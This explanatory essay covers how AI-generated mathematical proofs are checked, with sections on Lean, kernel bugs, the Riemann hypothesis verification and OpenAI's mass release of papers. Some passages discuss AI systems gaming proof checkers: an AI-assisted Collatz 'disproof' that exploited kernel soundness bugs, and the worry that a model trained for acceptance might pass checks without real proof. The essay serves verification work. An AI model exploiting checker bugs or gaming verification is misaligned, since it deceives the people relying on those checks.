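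Such a sum can count the solutions to a 3SAT problem, so a prover can convince a checker that no solution exists by proving that the count is zero. In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method, which other researchers had just introduced, and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the checker's work stays below a fixed power of n. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory below a fixed power of n, however long it takes. Theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP. It includes deciding which player can force a win in many board games, if the board can be any size and the number of moves is suitably limited.

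A related method lets the checker read less of a written proof. Reading a few random lines of an ordinary proof is a poor test, because the only mistake may be in one line out of a million. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and others proved in the early 1990s, states that any NP certificate can be encoded as a longer text that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen digits, however long the text is. If the claim is false, any text the prover writes will fail the test at least half the time. The encoding works by spreading the effect of each line over the whole text, much as two different formulas in the example above disagree almost everywhere.

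Both theorems apply only to exactly stated claims, and the prover must still do the hard work. In the sum with 100 variables, the prover must know totals of up to 10³⁰ values, which no computer could add up one by one. To prove a claim about an ordinary computation, the prover must at least have run the computation. In practice, the prover writes a probabilistically checkable proof by encoding a complete certificate it already has.

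For mathematical proofs, it is often simpler to have a computer read the whole proof. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), who teaches the PCP theorem, wrote that Lean had made the theorem obsolete for checking proofs. Interactive proofs have had more influence elsewhere, notably on zero-knowledge proofs, which do not reveal why a statement is true, and on debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge.

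### Is verification easier than generation?

Writers on AI often say that checking an answer is easier than producing one. John Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses factoring as its example and suggests that an unreliable AI system can still be useful if its answers are far easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei goes further and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

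Wei's reason is how developers train models by reinforcement learning. A model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the scores are quick and accurate, the model can learn from many attempts. This seems to explain why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming. It also means that success on easily checked tasks is poor evidence of how well the same systems do on tasks that are hard to check.

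Wei says the asymmetry has exceptions. By his account, following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing it, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also points out that preparation can make checking faster. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem in seconds. But a claimed advance rarely comes with one, because nobody knew the answer before.

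Wei's example of a website like Instagram is less convincing than his others. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site is working properly. A layperson can see that photographs load, but not whether the site would survive an attack or keep private messages private. A few successful visits are weak evidence of security or privacy, because both require that no failure exists.

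Some claims that no solution exists do have short certificates. For example, a map of the United States cannot be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring states differ. Nevada's five neighbours (California, Oregon, Idaho, Utah and Arizona) form a ring around it. A ring with an odd number of states needs three colours, so Nevada needs a fourth. But other maps cannot be coloured with three colours for more complicated reasons, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for all of them.

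Claims that something is the best possible have the same difficulty. Wei mentions the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, but this doesn't show that the 11 hexagons can't fit in a smaller one.

In matrix multiplication, proving that a bound is optimal took far more pages than proving the bound itself. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply large n×n matrices grows essentially no faster than n²·²⁵. The argument took 13 pages, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The November preprint proving that no arithmetical method can do better has 111 pages, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Proofs of optimality are not always longer, but they have to rule out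 every alternative, including methods that nobody has thought of.

No method of checking works for all programs. Suppose a program H could correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D stops, and stops if H predicts that D runs forever. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable. In the 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, including whether a program ever gives a wrong answer.

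People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and the program's author can supply the proof as a certificate. But some true statements about programs cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that a program with n states can take before stopping on a Turing machine, a very simple kind of computer. Aaronson reports that Elliot Glazer has shown that the standard axioms cannot determine the value of BB(230). If those axioms are sound, then some program with 230 states runs forever, but this cannot be proved from them. Even when a program does stop, it may be impossible to check this by running it. BB(10) is larger than Graham's number, so some program with 10 states stops only after more steps than a number with far too many digits to write out in the observable universe.

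Other claims have no exact statement to prove. Wei's example is a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but testing it would take years. A trial can produce evidence that the diet is healthy, but people have to decide what counts as healthy, whom to study and for how long. Judgments of importance are even less suited to a formal check. In November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. A computer can check the proof, but not Fortnow's view that it was, for the time being, the year's most important result in his field.

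The bandwidth asymmetry that Monperrus describes can arise even when each check takes less work than each discovery. He argues that automated papers need automated verification, and his rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Comparing only the amount of work assumes that finding and checking draw on the same resource. If checking takes a hundredth of the work of finding, but a machine does the finding ten thousand times as fast as a human can work, each check takes a hundred times as long as each discovery.

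The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, is an example of this. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture by its model, which used about three hours of heavy computation on average for each problem it solved in that release. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, then spent several weeks doing little besides trying to understand the proof, with help from colleagues and another AI model. OpenAI had also supplied a version in Lean, which a computer can check without understanding it.

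## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A computer can check a proof written in Lean line by line. If the check succeeds, the theorem in the file follows from a short list of axioms, whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. But the theorem in the file may not be the one in the announcement, and the checking program may have a bug. By late 2026 Lean's users had a routine for dealing with both problems, and in November they applied it to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

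### How Lean works

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem:

`theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The formal statement, that n + 0 = n for every natural number n, comes after the theorem's name. The proof comes after the symbol `:=` and is the single word `rfl`, a claim that the two sides are equal by definition. Lean accepts this proof, but it would report an error if the statement were n + 1 = n.

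Longer proofs rely on the same kind of check. Lean treats a statement as a type, or category of objects, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. The kernel checks every step and rejects any in which a function receives the wrong type of input, such as a proof of something other than A.

Authors rarely write out every step. They use tactics, commands that search for the steps, and Lean passes the result to the kernel. A faulty tactic can waste an author's time, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid step it produces.

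Most proofs also build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). An author can use any of these theorems without understanding its proof, because Lean checks that they apply it correctly. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to buying a part off the shelf.

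Lean accepts axioms without proof, and ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three of them. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an object from any collection known not to be empty. The third treats related objects as the same once an author has sorted them into groups.

An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning and records `sorry` as an extra axiom. Anyone can ask Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem, and an unexpected one is a reason for suspicion. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that a security company published in September 2026. The axiom list exposed it by showing a fourth axiom beyond the usual three. This axiom made Lean trust the output of a compiled program that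 the kernel had not checked.

### Buzzard's four questions

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is a sensible precaution, since a system trained to get proofs accepted might find an easier way to do so than proving the theorem.

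In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI system, in his post on the Xena blog:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the matching problem with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in Lean. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

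That faulty statement has no valid proof, so an attempt to prove it would reveal the mistake. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had also required n to be less than 3, for example, no n could meet both conditions. The theorem would then be true only because it covered no cases, and its proof would take a line or two. Lean would accept the proof, so only someone reading the statement would notice the error.

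Compiling means running Lean on all the source files. This can be risky with code from a stranger, because Lean files can run arbitrary commands as they compile. Buzzard uses a sandbox, an isolated environment in which harmful code cannot delete his files.

After reading and approving a formal statement, a person still needs to know that the code proves that exact statement. In a large repository, another file might change what a word or symbol means. A tool called Comparator guards against this. Someone first writes a short challenge file, which contains the statement with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof and imports only trusted definitions. Comparator then checks that the submitted theorem, including the definitions it depends on, matches the one in the challenge file.

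To test the kernel itself, checkers export the proof as a plain data file and run other kernels on it. These kernels read the data without executing any of the author's code.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The zeta function is the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part greater than 1. Mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of those other zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

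Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Levent Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. In ordinary notation, it says that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. A mathematician can compare this statement with the textbook version in about a minute.

The condition that s is not 1 is there because Mathlib assigns ζ(1) a value, although it has none in ordinary mathematics. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. David Loeffler's first formal statement left out the condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the number 1 would have been a false counterexample. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the value is about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference.

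Alpöge's release also proves four related theorems. Three are about Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble ζ and describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, .... Small details matter more in these theorems. Two of the statements cover only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Without "strictly", both would be false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0.

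Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the main checks on the day of the release with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. His log, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), covers 175,187 Lean files. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. All five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

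The table shows the state of each check at 22:05 UTC that evening. A thread is one of several streams of work that a computer runs in parallel.

| Check | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Rerun Lean's kernel on each compiled module (leanchecker) | Accepted all | Finished about 18:17 |
| nanoda, an independent kernel, on the full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
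| con-leche, newest version, on the full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparing the five statements with the challenge file | All matched | Under 4 min on 64 threads |
| lean4lean, another kernel, module by module | Accepted all | Finished about 21:55 |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels on the full export | Still running | No verdict |
| Comparator, from start to finish | Statements and axioms matched; kernels still running | No verdict |
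| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | Declined | No verdict |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron in the last row neither accepted nor rejected the proof. They stopped because they could not handle one kind of definition in it. The version of lean4lean supplied with Lean 4.36.0 could not read the files because Alpöge had used an earlier release of Lean. The lean4lean run in the table used a compatible version. Five modules exceeded that version's default step limit, and it accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

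The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, and several kernels had accepted the proof.

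They certified the proof before every checking program had finished. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that on the morning of 22 November, Lean's default and paranoid kernels were still checking the full export and Buzzard was waiting for Comparator. The early certification was still reasonable, because Lean's own kernel had already accepted every module separately and the independent kernels had accepted the whole proof.

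On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, made these checks easier by publishing a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that proves the same five theorems. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked it at the University of Waterloo, where he had already confirmed the original separately. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six kernels had accepted the shorter version by 26 November, in a run that took five hours.

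### An explanation and the AI's share of the work

The certification covers the output claim. The communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the new ideas, because the Lean files contain hardly any comments and explain almost nothing. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end, and that a prose version he had drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages. He did not publish it.

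With help from several AI systems, Rubinstein has begun a guide for people who know classical number theory. The 22 November version has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it fully proves. It therefore outlines the argument but is not yet a proof that people can check for themselves.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and gain insight from, so Alpöge's doesn't qualify. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematicians who proved them care a great deal that it is true, even if they never learn why. But a mathematician who hopes to use the method on another problem has gained little so far.

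The shorter version may help. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese-language news article, that volunteers who analysed the original found that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the code, and that the rest builds the mathematical tools it uses. Jay estimates, by scaling down from the 250,000 pages of prose, that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages. That is long, but specialists have read proofs of comparable length.

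A kernel also cannot check how the proof came about. Alpöge released a four-page note with a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, and he credits Claude with the decisive idea of adapting a method that had worked for a simpler, related problem. This account may well be accurate, but the kernel would accept the same code if Alpöge had supplied the idea, or if Claude had failed a thousand times first. The evidence for the account is his word and whatever records Anthropic holds.

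### When the kernel is wrong

A kernel is a computer program, so it can have bugs. A serious bug can let it accept a proof of something false, such as 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an author can then use that result to prove any statement.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

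A week later, Lean's creator attributed the fault to how the kernel handled definitions nested inside other definitions (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The kernel builds an auxiliary version of such a definition, and it never checked any part of the original that was missing from that version. An author could therefore hide an invalid expression in such a part. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it.

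More worryingly, nanoda had also accepted the disproof. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in a different programming language, so that it would be unlikely to share a bug with Lean's kernel. Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug that happened to let through the expression hidden in the disproof. That bug had already been fixed, but the disproof had passed a version that was a week old. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

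Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the episode as a failure of Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He argued that a kernel with fewer features, such as that of the older proof assistant HOL Light, is better protection. Developers can then build more complicated features outside the kernel from its simple rules, so a mistake in those features cannot produce a contradiction.

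Part of Paulson's argument soon needed revising. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, used an AI system specialised in security to look for further faults in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every fault Selsam found. So a second kernel helps, although it can't guarantee anything. Paulson's case for smaller kernels is unaffected, since a smaller program has fewer places for a bug.

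Another approach is to prove that a kernel is correct. Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved sound under close supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there is a way to interpret them all as true statements about sets (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept one.

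The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, which nearly all mathematicians take for granted. It also covers only con-leche's source code, and the compiler that turns that code into a working program might introduce a fault. To reduce that risk, Breitner had an AI system translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both programs.

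Anthropic's model wrote con-leche, a checker that later approved a proof by Anthropic's model. That would matter if con-leche were the only check, or if people had to trust Claude's assurance that it works. But Bailey's nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof, and Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. Anyone can read what that soundness proof establishes.

A kernel bug is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the Riemann result. The same proof would have to exploit a different fault in each of several kernels, two of which come with soundness proofs. The proof's 17 million lines of number theory are also evidence against a bug, because an author who had found a way to prove a contradiction would need only a few lines. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

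### When the statement itself is long

For the Riemann hypothesis, a person has to read about twenty lines, because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions. Other theorems depend on definitions that nobody had written in Lean before.

An extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

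In 2026, the AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification. According to Buzzard's post, the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define the groups on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

He considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the Lean definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But this only catches definitions that leave something out. If a definition were too broad and let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than the classification, and Lean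 would accept the proof, so people still need to read those 5,600 lines.

A conjecture without a proof lacks even this test. Buzzard gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A proposed Lean statement of it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib.

Checkers can also test definitions by deriving something familiar from them. Volunteers combined the Riemann proof with earlier Lean work to obtain Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so a reader who doubts Mathlib's definition of that function can check a statement about divisors instead. For any whole number n greater than 5,040, the sum of its divisors must be less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877. Maier reports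 that the combined result passed a full Comparator run.

Two formal versions of a theorem also help, if different people or systems wrote them. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, each with a Lean version. The second proof adds little assurance if the first is valid. But if the laboratories wrote their definitions independently, the two statements can be checked against each other, because Lean can confirm a proof that each implies the other.

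### When the proof is too big for the checker's computer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that an internal model had produced in 11 days. The model used an existing argument, and Xena's *FLT* (2026), by Buzzard, identifies its source as a 1995 account of the proof by Wiles and Taylor. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern version for some time. The Fermat proof has 13 million lines. For comparison, Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which took his team years, has roughly 500,000.

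Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code. His own computer ran out of memory almost immediately, and he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there.

Buzzard was right to insist, but he depended on the claimant for his equipment, and a dishonest company could in principle tamper with a machine it lends to a checker. The remedy is for others to repeat the check on their own computers. People at MIT, Waterloo and elsewhere did this with the Riemann proof, and they could compare their export files to make sure they were all checking the same thing.

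The time and hardware needed also depend on which part of the check someone repeats. Jay reports that compiling the original Riemann proof took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. Starting from Sutherland's export, con-leche takes under four minutes but needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than most personal computers have. The 76,000-line version compiles in one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine with 24 gigabytes.

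But not every proof will be rewritten this way. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects this large, and that Lean's developers are working on formats that would let a kernel check a large proof in stages. Until they succeed, the largest proofs will have fewer outside checkers than small ones, and most of those checkers will be institutions with powerful computers.

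### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Laboratories often publish a paper for people to read and Lean code for computers to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains why the paper isn't necessarily correct even if the code compiles.

They begin with the school-level theorem that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. The Lean proof established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

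In autoformalisation, an AI system usually writes a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If the paper has an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

The main case that Bastounis and colleagues examine is more serious and concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow driven by an outside force can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ in places.

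One is a lemma about a function G whose derivative in a certain direction is a given smooth function F. The paper bounds the size of the first m derivatives of G using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims.

The paper's version nevertheless looks right. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant divided by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Recovering G can multiply that by up to about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ, so each term is at most a constant divided by |k|³. In two dimensions these terms have a finite sum, as the lemma requires. The Lean proof uses a cruder estimate, with 1/|k|⁴, and so needs one more derivative, which F has because it is smooth.

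They also found a larger discrepancy in a step that bounds the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the difference between two flows. The bound in the corresponding Lean theorem also involves how steeply that difference varies, and it is proved by a different argument. Neither bound can simply replace the other.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the formal theorem to be correct, and they explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They argue that because Lean has not checked the written proof, referees need to scrutinize the paper as they would any other.

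They also prove that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve, so no program can translate every possible text correctly. It is still possible to compare a particular lemma with its Lean version by hand, as they did, though they found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

The difference matters most to mathematicians who want to use part of the paper. Those who need only the final theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but anyone who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives has to read the written argument, because it is the only support for that lemma.

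## How do mathematicians check AI-written proofs that no program has checked?

When an AI-written proof comes without Lean code, mathematicians check it by reading it, as they did with Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This worked well in May 2026, when OpenAI had one short proof and nine mathematicians willing to study it. In October the company published 722 papers in a single day, and nobody appears to have counted how many of them outsiders have read.

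### The unit distance disproof

The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points that can be exactly distance 1 apart among n points on a plane. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found finer grids that do slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ greater than 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᵟ once n is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

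On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof constructs larger and larger sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵟ unit distances, for some fixed δ > 0. It doesn't give a value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ = 0.014 works.

Small grids show where the extra pairs come from. In a grid with spacing 1/5, a point far from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance exactly 1. Four lie straight up, down, left or right, and the other eight lie at an angle, because 3² + 4² = 5². With spacing 1/65, the point has 36 such neighbours, because 65 is 5 × 13 and both primes are sums of two squares. Erdős's method in effect includes more and more such primes. But each one makes the grid finer and requires many more points, so the number of neighbours grows very slowly compared with n.

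The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The points of an ordinary grid correspond to numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces this system with a sequence of larger ones, in which the same primes split into more and more factors. The number of neighbours then grows as fast as a fixed power of n. Number theorists already knew that suitable systems exist, but they had not used them on this problem.

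OpenAI staff asked Daniel Litt, who knew this area of number theory, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight others then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released with its announcement. It gives a complete proof in a few pages, simpler than the model's. The model's proof controlled many primes at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. The paper's worked example uses the prime 101 and gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive δ disproves the conjecture.

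The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes the nine as having verified the proof, but they did not each verify it separately. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, writes that he lacks the background in number theory to assess the argument in detail. OpenAI chose the checkers, and Scientific American reports that it solicited the companion paper. Neither point matters much now, because any number theorist can check the short proof without trusting the people who wrote it.

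The companion paper also names earlier work that the model's paper had not properly cited. One of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, points out that readers would assume a human author who left out such work had never seen it. They can't assume this of a model trained on the literature. According to a footnote, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, but people then used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to improve the exposition, so outsiders did not read the model's raw output.

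Victor Wang, another of the nine, says checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages and needs only graduate-level number theory. He suspects that people would have been less willing to check the details of a longer proof. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses that a short list would be enough for this proof, beginning with "Look for a counterexample". This may also have helped make the check quick, since an expert who can rebuild an argument from hints doesn't have to follow it line by line.

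Other mathematicians started using the result almost at once, which is a further check. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (June 2026) cites an online discussion of the best possible exponent that began the day after the announcement.

Mathematicians can't confirm by reading a proof that a model found it alone, but a later experiment makes that more plausible in this case. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes running a different AI system, based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same problem without internet access. That system produced a 22-page draft with the same central construction, although the researchers who set up the run already knew that the conjecture was false.

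### 722 papers in one day

In May, OpenAI had the proof checked before announcing it, but in October it published first. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, set up a procedure for revising papers, and planned to fund workshops on understanding the major results. The model had begun training only 39 days before the release, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

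News reports give different totals for the release, partly because they count different things. The main sources are *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026); Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026); Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge; and Buzzard's post on the Xena blog.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
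|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Open problems that OpenAI gave the model | Leech and colleagues |
| 372 | Problems on which OpenAI reported a result | Leech and colleagues |
| 377 | Results, as counted by Quanta Magazine | Torres |
| 722 | Papers released on 6 October | Retraction Watch |
| 300 of 719 | Papers whose main result OpenAI said it had formalised | Signal Desk |
| 290 | Theorems that come with Lean code | Xena |
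| About 38 of the 290 | Theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result | Xena |

The 377 is evidently a count of results, not papers, but it is unclear why it is five higher than 372. The Lean figures also differ slightly. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, whereas 290 out of 722 is about 40%. OpenAI planned to keep adding formalisations, so the counts may reflect different dates.

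By Buzzard's figures, only about 250 of the papers, roughly a third, come with Lean code that states their main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code's main theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena suggests that the company released the papers before some of the formalisations were finished. Still, a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. OpenAI's earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included a Lean proof of every argument.

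OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three papers. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. This brought the total to 17 of 722 papers, or 2.4%, within four days. The true error rate is probably higher, because people can only report errors in papers they have examined.

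The papers also rely on one another. One of the most important of them claims to settle whether any algorithm can decide if a given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Checking all 62 pages of that paper would not be enough to confirm the theorem, because the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. Outsiders had not confirmed those results when Leech and colleagues wrote.

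Outsiders have examined some papers closely. Moshkovitz spent several weeks on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote a digest of several results, including a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. That paper came with Lean code, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a stronger result, so the theorem no longer depends on the 199-page proof. But these problems attract readers because they are famous. Even so, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was still referring on 22 October to "claimed proofs" of two versions of the Kakeya conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

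### Reading without the usual clues

Readers can no longer judge a piece of work by how fluent it is, as the physics paper that Woit described shows. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao said that weak mathematicians used to give themselves away because they were also weak writers and emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

Readers can also no longer question the author. In Zulip Chat Archive's *AI-written mathematical proofs* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl explains why human proofs are more reliable than their text alone suggests. Authors can often supply a missing argument, as Wiles eventually did, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. The October papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, and the model that wrote them was not available to the public when they came out.

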